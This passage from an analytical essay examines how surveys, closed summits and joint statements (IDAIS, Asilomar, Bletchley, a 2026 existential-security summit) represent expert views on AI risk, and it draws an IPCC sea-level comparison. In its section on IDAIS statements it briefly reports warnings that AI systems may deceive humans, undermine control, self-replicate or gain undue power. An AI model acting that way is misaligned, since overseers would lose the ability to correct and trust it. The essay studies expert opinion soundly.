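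Experts did worse than superforecasters on some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was also less accurate. Across all 38 questions, the differences in accuracy between the groups were small and not statistically significant. Individual participants did much better than members of the public, but they did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

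The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would help settle the argument about 2100, but they found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants held much the same range of views about extinction as the least accurate. The scores therefore don't yet show which side is more reliable. They may also be too noisy to reveal a real difference, since there were only 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving trends or rare events.

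The Olympiad result weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. It has less bearing on whether AI will try to kill people or could do so easily. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI this century, so they can accept that it is coming faster without raising their estimates of extinction risk much.

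A larger batch of questions is due to resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The institute's expert panel since 2025

The institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in the summer of 2025 and plans to run it for three years. It regularly surveys 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. Unlike the tournament, the panel does not have the two camps debate each other.

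*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out the first results in full. Experts expected AI to have large effects on work, science and electricity use by 2040, roughly on the scale of electricity or the car, but they disagreed widely about how fast this would happen. Leaders of AI companies had been far more bullish than the experts or the public.

Later surveys have dealt with more specific disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers whether AI will speed up its own development, which some experts think could lead to an explosion in its abilities. The concerned participants and the sceptics had a similar dispute over how quickly very capable AI would become overwhelmingly powerful.

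People can disagree about what forecasters think even when the forecasts are published. In February 2026 the institute reported when superforecasters expected AI to beat them on its own forecasting test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to the word "bullish" and argued that the full report was very different from the institute's summary. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, has an interest in the answer. But readers could at least check the institute's summary against the full report, which they can't do with a summary of a closed meeting.

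The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how, in June 2026, the panel returned for the first time to a question from its first survey, on AI's overall effect on society by 2040. Repeating questions gives organisers of closed sessions a comparison group they would otherwise have to recruit. They could ask their own participants the panel's questions before and after a meeting. If the participants' estimates rose by five points while the panel's stayed level, something about the meeting probably changed them. If both rose by five points, the news is a better explanation, as it was for several of the worried participants in the spring of 2023.

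## A closed summit of AI safety leaders in 2026

In 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, held the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. The summit's aim differed from that of the Forecasting Research Institute, which had recruited sceptics to debate worried experts. The Centre later published a survey of attendees and a list of points on which they broadly agreed. Little else about the event is public. One reader who searched for it by name found only the survey results and some material about an earlier summit.

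That earlier summit gives some idea of how the centre chooses its guests. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) announced a residential event for about 160 people. A committee of eight advisers selected some guests for their work and how much they might help the others, and about 25 more people recommended less well-known contacts. Labenz and Thomson hoped the conversations would change some people's minds. The centre may have done things differently in 2026, but an event meant to change people's minds needs a survey afterwards as well as one before.

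### The survey

Attendees answered the survey in February 2026, before the summit. The results cover the 59 who agreed to let the organisers share their answers, and the organisers acknowledge that this adds to the bias from who attended. If the summit was about as large as the one in 2023, those 59 were a little over a third of attendees.

| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
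|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |
| Year by which there is a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |
| Year by which there is a 25% chance of AGI (48 answers) | 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | 2026 to 2040 |

The mean estimate of the risk was 34%, well above the median, because nine people gave 70% or more. If those nine averaged 80%, the other 50 averaged about 26%.

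An attendee could have truthfully reported the summit's results in a way that suggested either a consensus or a deep split. At least three-quarters of the leaders put the risk of disaster above 10%, but at least a quarter thought disaster was as likely as not, and another quarter put the risk at 14% or less. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, a 361-fold difference in odds. The lowest estimate equaled AI researchers' median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so even the least worried respondent at the summit was about as worried as a typical AI researcher.

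That comparison is rough because the summit's question asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause and did not mention AI. One respondent was thinking partly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most of the others presumably had AI in mind, but 25% is not strictly an estimate of the risk from AI.

"Disempowerment" was harder to define. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even now. Two people who both answered 25% could therefore have meant different things, and one might have been content with a future that the other counted as a catastrophe.

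The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopted it. Several respondents noted that this includes manual work, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in expected dates would account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

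The survey's strongest agreement appears to be on dates, with half of the answers falling within a span of about five years. One commenter on the results contrasted this with the range that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had recently given for the arrival of superintelligence, which ran from 2027 to 2195. Another commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's range shows how unsure one person was, while the table shows how far apart the respondents' best guesses were. Even if every respondent's best guess were 2033, many of them could still consider 2060 plausible.

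### More effort on which danger?

The survey also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into work on various dangers "on the current margin". The clearest result concerned takeovers by humans, in which a small group uses AI to seize power and perhaps sets up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more or much more effort on this. The average answer was +0.78 on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average was +0.51 for "better futures" work, which tries to make the long-term future go well and not only to avoid disaster.

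Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that Coxon and Hubinger wrote about, averaged −0.14. The organisers called this perhaps the most surprising result for this audience. But if all 59 people answered, the scores add up to only about −8, so eight people answering one step higher would have brought the average to about zero. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

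One respondent explained that all the dangers deserved much more support and that the answers reflected which seemed most neglected. The answers don't show that respondents feared dictators more than misaligned AI, since someone who considers misaligned AI the greatest threat could still think it already gets its share of the funding.

The question was also ambiguous about where the resources would come from. A commenter called Jan, whose criticisms started most of the later argument, guessed that some attendees had imagined the field growing and asked for more of everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another. Two people with the same priorities could then give misaligned AI a +1 and a −1.

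Respondents could also name up to three types of work that needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15%. One respondent wanted slowing or pausing AI to be a separate category and would have given it "much more". Several others might have agreed, but the answers don't show this because the questionnaire grouped the options differently.

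### The points of consensus

Before the summit, attendees wrote memos for one another. The organisers later drew on these for a list of "areas of broad consensus":

- the field is short of talented people, not money;
- current safety frameworks and tests are necessary but insufficient;
- dangers from AI that obeys its owners, such as concentration of power, could matter as much as misalignment and deserve far more attention;
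- being ready for many possible futures is more important than predicting the right one;
- companies are shaping the character of AI systems now, mostly without much reflection.

They also listed three open debates. The first was about timelines and the level of risk, where the survey results show most of the disagreement. The second was about how well alignment was going. The third was about whether handing alignment research over to AI is a real plan or, as some memos suggested, just building superintelligence and hoping it goes well.

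Readers can check only the third of the five points against the survey, and the match is loose, since wanting more resources for a danger is different from thinking it could be as important as misalignment. For the other four, the organisers don't report how many memos made the point, how many people wrote them, or how many attendees disagreed. They infer a consensus on readiness from memos that proposed crisis plans, scenario exercises and resilient infrastructure. But people who propose crisis plans presumably favour them, and an attendee who thought them a waste of time might not have written a memo saying so.

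Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the published summary. The organisers say they checked every claim by hand and found no errors. That is reassuring about the percentages, which are either right or wrong. It's harder to check whether the memos show "broad consensus", because two careful readers could disagree, and outsiders don't have the memos.

A summary of private opinion can be useful if readers know whose summary it is. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Benjamin Todd (2024) described the main themes of more than 25 one-to-one conversations he had held around a similar summit that February. He couldn't name the people, but he said he had chosen ones he thought worth listening to, and he asked anyone with a different impression to speak up. Readers could treat his summary as one well-connected man's account, whereas the phrase "areas of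 broad consensus" sounds more like a measurement.

### The complaint about the guest list and the reading list

Jan described the exercise as an echo chamber. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, asked them to read memos by some of the most prominent believers in those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers". Jan associated the ideas with the circles around effective altruism, the Constellation research centre in Berkeley and Trajan House, an office building in Oxford, and guessed that these ideas made up about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Several widely read memos by high-status people had promoted work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, and this work was then the survey's clearest priority.

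Ollie Rodriguez, an organiser who used to post as Ollie Base and is listed as the centre's AI events lead, conceded that the programme included talks on takeovers by humans, that some of the most popular memos stressed the same danger, and that some people had answered the survey after reading them. Rodriguez did not have the full data, but thought that many had probably answered before opening the memos and before the full programme came out, and that many would have thought about these questions long before. At first the organisers picked out memos for attendees to read, but they soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of aligned AI did very well in the voting, and some of the organisers' original picks did less well.

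The voting is decent evidence against the charge that the organisers steered their guests. If attendees voted down some of the recommended memos, they were not just following instructions. But the voting doesn't address the criticism of the guest list, because the organisers had invited everyone who voted. Latecomers can also see from a ranking by votes what is popular, so it could encourage conformity as well as persuasion.

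The timing question should be easy to settle, because survey software normally records when each person submits an answer. The organisers could compare answers submitted before the memos were available with those submitted afterwards. If 73% of the early group already wanted more work on takeovers by humans, the memos didn't create that majority. If only half did, Jan's case would be much stronger, although people who answer early may differ from those who answer late.

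### How much selection alone can do

The invitations could have produced a majority even if no memo changed anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI risk and 300 of them hold some view. The organisers invite a quarter of those 300 and a twentieth of the other 700. Then 75 guests hold the view and 35 don't, so 68% of the guests hold it before anyone has spoken, compared with 30% of the field.

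More generally, if a share *p* of the field holds a view and holders are *k* times as likely as others to end up in the room, then

share of the room = pk ÷ (pk + 1 − p).

In the example *p* is 0.3 and *k* is 5, which gives 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 68%.

Even without blatant favouritism, several small advantages can multiply to make holders of the view five times as likely to appear in the published results. They might be twice as likely to receive an invitation, twice as likely to accept it, and 25% more likely to fill in the survey and let the organisers publish their answers.

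In the survey, 73% of respondents wanted more work on takeovers by humans. If only 30% of the field held that view, people who held it would have to be about 6.3 times as likely as others to be among the respondents (*k* = 6.3). If half the field held it, a *k* of 2.7 would be enough, and if 73% did, the result would require no selection. We can't tell from this calculation which is true, because the survey went only to people connected with the summit.

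Rodriguez agreed that the guests leaned towards the ideas Jan had named, and thought this fair for an event about existential risk. It is a fair way to plan a useful meeting, but another commenter replied that this missed the point because other groups care about existential risk too. The commenter listed five: people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how AI systems and societies interact, and people around Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented.

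Adding the missing groups might not have changed the median risk estimate much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Pause AI would presumably have raised it, and many academics would have lowered it. The estimates would have been more spread out. The result on takeovers by humans seems more likely to have changed, since someone who expects any superintelligence to kill everybody has little reason to move effort from misaligned AI to would-be dictators.

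The same commenter suggested judging a guest list more strictly, by whether the organisers invited each group's fiercest critics of the prevailing view. The commenter's suggestions included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. The commenter didn't know exactly who had been invited, but expected the summit to do "not great, not terrible". Other readers mentioned people that even a broader summit on existential security would probably miss. Researchers who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't think of attending, and people who expect AGI in a century have little reason to make a career of AI safety.

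### What a second survey would have added

The summit does better than most closed meetings on the test's first question, whether participants already held their views. The 59 respondents gave their risk estimates before the sessions began, so the sessions can't have produced the 25% median. The answers about takeovers by humans are weaker evidence of existing views because of the memos, and four of the five points of consensus have no earlier measurement.

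The organisers published no survey from after the summit, so outsiders can't tell whether the discussions moved the median to 35%, moved it to 15%, or left it unchanged. The second question therefore has no answer. The third has none either, because no group of sceptics read the same memos and held the same discussions. That kind of comparison exposed the polarization in Colorado. On the fourth question, the respondents clearly don't resemble AI researchers in general, and the organisers warn that the group was self-selected. Jan and Rodriguez were arguing about whether the respondents resemble everyone who works on existential risk.

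A comparison group for that argument would not be hard to find. In 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a smaller gathering of effective altruism leaders, asked the wider community many of the same survey questions as their invitees and published both sets of answers. Only 36 community members replied, and the organisers doubted that they were representative. They also warned readers to treat the invitees' answers as the average view of those who had accepted an invitation, and reported that attendees had lots of disagreements both when they arrived and when they left.

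## Closed dialogues that publish a joint statement on AI risk

The organisers of the 2026 summit inferred a consensus from memos that attendees had written for other purposes. Some closed meetings instead ask participants to sign a joint statement. This seems like a better record because it shows who agreed, but readers see only the final wording, not the arguments that led participants to cut the rest.

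The main example on extreme AI risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists and policy specialists from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, started the series in 2023. Their co-founders were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The non-profit Safe AI Forum runs the meetings. There have been five, most recently in London in April 2026.

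### From the guest list to the signature

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published *International AI safety dialogues*, which gives advice on running this kind of meeting, in the month the series began. They had little experience of such dialogues, but drew on histories of earlier scientific meetings, handbooks for unofficial diplomacy and their own knowledge of AI policy. Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, so the advice is a reasonable guide to what the organisers were aiming for.

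They recommend inviting people who will "engage constructively", such as those keen to work with others on AI safety. They also want guests with varied opinions of the other countries taking part. These criteria make sense for a meeting between rivals, but they probably exclude anyone who thinks extinction risk is a fantasy.

For the meeting itself, they recommend a norm like the Chatham House Rule and treating the discussion as joint inquiry rather than negotiation. Facilitators should point out where people agree before exploring where they don't. If the main group is deadlocked, facilitators can split it into smaller ones, which may find a position that everyone can share. This helps the group finish a text, but the text won't show the deadlock, which was also evidence of what people believed.

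Participants draft these statements quickly. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists produced a statement on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. In Venice that September, participants spent the first half of the event on the text and then presented it to policy experts and former heads of state, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. In London, they drafted and signed a statement within three days. Anyone with a serious objection to the Beijing text had to raise it, persuade the others and agree new wording before the officials arrived.

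Participants can decline to sign. More than 20 people attended the first dialogue, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, and only some of them signed, according to Tsinghua AIR, the Tsinghua University institute that Zhang founded. IDAIS lists 19 signatories. The others may have disagreed, needed an employer's permission or had a rule against signing anything, but the organisers have not published the reasons.

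Zhang, a founder of IDAIS, helped convene the Venice meeting and praised the series in the announcement, but he isn't on IDAIS's list of Venice signatories. The omission doesn't show that he objected, since the web page may be incomplete.

Not every signatory helped draft the statement. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, is among the 31 signatories of the Venice statement, but she joined the meeting on its second day, when the scientists were presenting the statement to policymakers. Six of the others worked for the Safe AI Forum, its sponsor FAR.AI or the event's co-host, the Berggruen Institute. They may well have agreed with all of it, but signatures from the organisers are not much evidence of what the guests thought.

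### What the statements contain

| Meeting | Main subject | The danger, in the statement's words |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated research and regulation | "unacceptable risks to humanity" |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems | "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety, verification | "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" |
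| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control" |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks using AI | "societal-scale harm" |

The Beijing text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the most blunt. Under its red lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or act to "unduly increase its power and influence". No system should carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. The last red line forbids systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the others. The signatories wanted developers to have to show that their systems would stay within these limits, and countries to allow AI products into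 their markets only from places with matching rules.

In Venice the participants turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes an international body to coordinate national AI safety authorities, which would prepare for emergencies together. Before deploying the most capable models, developers would have to submit a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the model is safe. The signatories also asked for research into how states could check safety claims by developers and by each other.

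The Shanghai statement was the first to describe the danger as already visible. It says that some current systems have shown the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, interpreted the change in its *Special Edition* as a heightened sense of urgency.

The London Declaration is mostly about people who use AI as a weapon. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises its warning that terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors with little technical capacity will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. The full text, which Tsinghua AIR (2026) reproduces in Chinese and English, adds that some damage is now likely. It mentions loss of control over AI only in the closing paragraph,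 as one of the "broader set of risks ahead".

That change of subject has at least two explanations. AI's hacking abilities had improved very quickly, so the participants may have turned to the most pressing danger. Or they may have chosen a danger that governments and companies would find easier to discuss. Both could be true, and we can't tell from the text. Its forecast is unusually useful for a joint statement because readers will be able to judge by April 2027 whether it was right.

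### Had the signatories said it before?

The best-known participants had already expressed concern publicly. In May 2023, five months before the first dialogue, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Zhang and the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which was meant to help people who found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Anyone who had signed it had little left to disclose at Ditchley Park.

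Even the dialogues' most specific demand also appeared elsewhere. The Ditchley statement asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Within days, a paper called *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* made much the same demand. Its authors included all four founders of the dialogues, along with Hinton and two other people who would sign in Beijing, Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield.

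The later statements also come from an overlapping group. IDAIS's lists for the first four meetings contain 106 signatures from 58 people. Six people signed all four statements, and 21 of the 32 Shanghai signatories had signed at least one earlier statement. Concordia AI saw a "growing consensus" among Chinese and international experts in the Shanghai meeting, but a series of meetings can produce more signatures without many more people agreeing.

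Signatures from people who had said less in public are more informative. The Beijing signatories included Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu. Two months later, Zhipu was one of 16 companies that signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu's commitment is consistent with Zhang meaning what he signed in Beijing, although the company may also have had commercial or diplomatic reasons.

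Yao has also expressed similar concerns outside the dialogues. In a July 2025 Yicai Global interview, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he discussed the worry that people would struggle to control AI once it became smarter than them. A single interview is weaker evidence than an anonymous survey, but it shows him taking the same position without co-signatories.

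### What two signatories could mean by the same sentence

The Venice statement begins by describing AI that "meets and surpasses human intelligence". It says that experts "agree these AI systems are likely to be developed in the coming decades" and that "many of them" expect this to happen "imminently".

A sceptic and an alarmed signatory could both honestly sign the statement. The sceptic might give such AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2070 and put the chance of a resulting catastrophe at 0.1%, while the alarmed signatory might expect it by 2030 and put the chance of catastrophe at 40%.

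| Phrase | What the sceptic means | What the alarmed expert means |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts agree" | Most people at this meeting think so | Serious people no longer dispute it |
| "likely" | A bit more than 50% | Almost certain |
| "in the coming decades" | By about 2070 | Within this decade, and certainly the next |
| "many of them" | Some colleagues, not including me | Most of the people who build these systems |
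| "imminently" | Whatever those colleagues mean by it | In two or three years |

Someone who thought that human-level AI would probably never arrive, or would take two centuries, could not honestly sign the sentence. But this part of the agreement extends beyond people at closed meetings. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

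The next sentence warns that loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". The sceptic at 0.1% and the alarmed expert at 40% could both agree with this, even though their estimates differ 400-fold. Futurism complained that the statement was vague about what the risks are, and it is even vaguer about how large they are.

The organisers' announcement changes the meaning again by reporting that the participants agreed highly capable AI "could potentially be developed imminently". Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of that can accept this wording without being one of the "many" who, according to the statement, expect it to happen.

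A red line can attract even wider agreement because it doesn't involve a forecast. The sceptic may support a ban on AI that copies itself because they see no harm in forbidding something they think nobody will build. Red lines are also useful because people with different probabilities can still agree on what to forbid, and a regulator may not need them to agree on anything else. But words like "unduly" are open to interpretation. An AI agent that rents extra computers to finish a job has increased its power, and the sceptic and the alarmed expert could disagree about whether it had done so unduly.

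### How drafting changes a group's position

Suppose ten experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. They want to publish a sentence of the form "the risk is at least X%". If everyone must agree, X can be at most 1, and if nine of the ten are enough, it can be at most 2. The median estimate is 10%, but a group that needs unanimity can't publish that as a minimum, because four of its members think it's too high.

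So consensus drafting can make a group sound less worried than most of its members are. It can also make experts in general sound more worried than they are, if the organisers didn't invite anyone with a low estimate. The lowest estimate among the 59 people who answered the 2026 summit's survey was 5%, so they could have unanimously declared the risk to be at least 5%. Up to half of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey might have considered that figure too high.

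Groups more often avoid this problem by leaving the number out. Something like this seems to have happened to the Venice statement, which exists in two versions. In the version published in the magazine Noema, the signatories want safety research funds to grow to "a third of AI research and development" (recommendations reproduced in Gardels, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). In the other, they want "a significant fraction". The versions also define a safety case differently, either as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe or as a transparent demonstration by developers that the probability of harm is low.

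It isn't clear which version came first. If "a third" did, somebody may have found it too specific, although the Beijing signatories had accepted "at least one third" six months earlier. A company with a $10 billion research budget would owe about $3.3 billion a year under the "a third" version, but under the other it could argue that $300 million was significant.

Translation can cause a similar problem. The English text of the London statement refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", but the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is presumably a slip, and none of the recommendations depends on it. Still, signatories would probably have caught it if they had checked both versions closely, which is a reason not to read too much into any single phrase.

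Topics can also disappear from a statement without anyone deciding against them. "Existential" is in the Beijing statement but not in the Venice or London ones. A drafter might have removed the word because someone in the group didn't believe the risk was existential, because the word would distract the policymakers, or because the meeting was about something else, and outsiders can't tell which.

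Silence about disagreement is the hardest of these effects to detect. A participant who disagrees with one clause of a long statement has to sign all of it, refuse to sign, or delay everyone else. Most reasonable people will sign, so a signature on a text with dozens of recommendations is weak evidence that the signer supports any particular one.

### When a signature is strong evidence

A signature is better evidence of belief if signing is risky for the signatory. An executive who signs a call to limit the product his company sells, or to make it spend a third of its research budget on safety, risks having to defend that to shareholders, while a professor who has warned about AI for years loses nothing by signing another warning. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in both Venice and Shanghai, although he could easily have attended without signing.

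Agreement between people from rival countries can also be persuasive. American and Chinese scientists have different employers, funders and governments, so a shared conclusion is less likely to come from a single source of pressure. They also take some risk by meeting at all. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may accuse the scientists of improperly engaging with an adversary, which could damage their careers.

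But the risk of signing depends on what the signatory's government already says. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government on average, which may limit what they can say. Some signatories have held office, such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said people should always remain in control of AI. A year later, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A Chinese scientist who signed a similar warning in 2023 may have been taking a risk. By summer 2026, the same warning was close to official policy, and contradicting it would arguably have been riskier than signing it.

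The Western and Chinese participants are also less independent of each other than one would expect of experts from different countries. The same organisation invited them, they attended the same talks, and many had met at earlier dialogues. Their agreement is better evidence that experts from the two countries can find common ground than that they would have reached the same conclusion separately.

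### Votes, chairs' summaries and disclaimers

Other organisers have tried to record agreement without asking everyone to sign the same long text.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, came closest to measuring it. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, participants discussed and rewrote a draft list of principles in small groups. The institute then surveyed them on each version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% agreed with. This procedure avoided much of the problem of silence, because participants could reject one principle and accept another. The 90% threshold also prevented a single objector from blocking a principle.

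Even if 90% of participants supported each principle, fewer than 90% may have supported all 23. If every principle had exactly 90% support and people's objections were unrelated, the share who agreed with all 23 would be 0.9²³, or about 9%. The true share was probably much higher, since some principles would have had more than 90% support and the same few people may have objected to several. The list also omits the proposals that failed and how close they came to being adopted.

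The threshold doesn't prevent vagueness either. One of the Asilomar principles calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is the harm multiplied by its probability, and the participants disagreed about the probability. Someone who thought it was one in a billion could vote for the principle while planning to do nothing about the risk.

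At the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the chair of each roundtable wrote a short summary for publication. The summary on loss of control treated existential risk as an open question about future systems, not a property of existing ones. Chairs' summaries have an advantage over a joint statement because a chair can report disagreement without asking participants to resolve it, but readers must then rely on one person's judgment of the balance of opinion. The governments at the summit, including the United States and China, separately negotiated the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but doesn't use the word "existential".

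Some organisers warn readers not to treat their summary as a joint position. In December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop under the Chatham House Rule, where more than 20 researchers and professionals discussed testing AI systems. Concordia AI cautioned that the published account reflects "some common views" and that participants don't necessarily endorse all of it. But the account also reports what "the participants recognized" without saying how many did, so a journalist who skips the disclaimer could conclude that they all agreed.

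The 2025 Athens Roundtable, held in London, shows how an organiser can influence the outcome before anyone speaks. More than 140 people from government, industry, universities and campaign groups attended. The Future Society, the non-profit that convened them, writes in *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) that the agenda grew out of several months of its own research, advocacy and coalition-building. In September 2025 it had helped to present a campaign for AI red lines at the United Nations. This is not improper, and The Future Society is open about it. But if people who accept an invitation from a red-lines campaigner agree that some risks are unacceptable, their agreement is little evidence of what those who stayed away think.

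Singapore's government has sought agreement on something easier, which research to do. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The consensus covers research priorities and not the size of the danger, since a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still want better ways to test AI systems. The contributors to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a Chinese government-affiliated research academy. At least three of them, Hu Naying, Ong Chen Hui and Saad Siddiqui, had also signed an IDAIS statement, which is another reason not to assume that each such document represents a new group of experts.

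By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) includes disagreement in its text. 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and together had full discretion over the content. The report isn't a joint declaration, and it carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it.

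That freedom lets the writers describe a disagreement instead of choosing wording that avoids it. The January 2025 edition reported that experts' opinions on the likelihood of losing control of AI varied greatly. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest probability but was severe enough to deserve attention. A legislator can learn more from that than from "could lead to catastrophic outcomes", though it makes a weaker headline. The report would be more useful if it also gave the number of experts who held each view.

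A joint statement can also keep differences visible by making a short request and letting signatories attach personal comments. All 1,386 current signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* endorsed the same request for tools to slow AI development. One added that this would work only if it were international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. A negotiated text would have either left out this condition or committed every signatory to it.

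### West Antarctica in the 2007 climate report

The best-documented case of consensus writing that may have understated a danger comes from climate science. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments, projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century, depending on emissions. Those figures left out any future rapid change in the flow of the ice sheets.

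The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by several metres. In 2001 the IPCC judged it very unlikely that the sheet would add substantially to sea levels this century. Then in 2002 the Larsen B ice shelf, elsewhere in Antarctica, broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Existing models couldn't reproduce this behaviour, so when the IPCC wrote its next report, it could no longer trust its earlier judgement but had no agreed way to replace it.

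In *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012), Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer used interviews and IPCC documents to reconstruct what happened next. They found that the explanation was partly new evidence and partly a change in how the IPCC divided the work. The 2001 report had a chapter on sea level, while the 2007 report split the subject between chapters with different authors. The choice of authors and the way they worked together made it harder for them to agree on a range for West Antarctica, and they didn't give one.

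Oppenheimer and others argued in *Science* in 2007 that the pursuit of consensus can lead assessments to leave out extreme possibilities. Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer later made the broader claim that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and fear being called alarmist, so their mistakes tend to be underestimates. If that is also true of AI researchers, a cautious joint statement would be a reason to suspect that its authors were privately more worried.

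The 2007 report has a good defence, because it disclosed the omission. Its summary for policymakers said that these effects were too poorly understood to give an upper bound, and that larger values were possible. As an illustration, it said that if ice flow increased in step with warming, this would add 10 to 20 centimetres to the top of the range. A precise figure for West Antarctica would have been partly invented. The fault may lie more with readers who quoted 59 centimetres as a maximum.

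The IPCC's 2013 report lends some support to the critics. It gave a likely range of 26 to 82 centimetres of sea-level rise for the last two decades of the century and included some changes in ice flow, though it also used different emissions scenarios. But the panel doesn't always understate risks. Another volume of the 2007 assessment wrongly claimed, because of poor checking, that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035.

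By 2021 the IPCC had a better way to handle the problem. It gave a likely range for sea level rise and separately stated that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, because scientists were so uncertain about the ice sheets. People who doubted the extreme case could accept that sentence without predicting such a rise. A joint statement on AI risk could likewise give the range that most participants accept and the worst outcome that a stated share of them consider plausible.

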